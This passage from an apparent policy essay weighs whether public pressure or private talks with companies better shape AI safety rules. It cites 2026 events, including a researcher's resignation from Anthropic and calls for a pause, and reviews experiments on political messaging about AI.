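| Can anyone still keep the subject quiet? | Yes, for some issues and for a time | No, the movement is growing anyway |
| Who gains from private talks? | Both sides, if companies compromise | Mostly companies |
| Can specialists steer a popular movement? | Not precisely enough | Enough to make joining it worthwhile |
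| Does public pressure produce good safety rules? | It blocks bad proposals better than it designs good ones | Governments will not act without it |
| Do agreements made in advance last? | International ones mostly fail | They need organised supporters |

On the first question, events have gone against Leicht. In August 2026 he said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that many politicians were still avoiding the subject, but that the next Congress would feel it had to act. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) found likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding it too. Then, on 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,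 2026) described a surge in public attention. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause within days. Specialists can probably still work unnoticed on testing methods, but no longer on whether to slow AI down.

Experiments on campaigning offer little support for either side. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the intended direction but made them less willing to take political action, which would hinder anyone trying to build a movement. They also reduced support for extreme petitions, whereas Leicht expects attention to make AI politics more volatile. But the messages were about jobs and automation, and people may respond differently to a warning about extinction.
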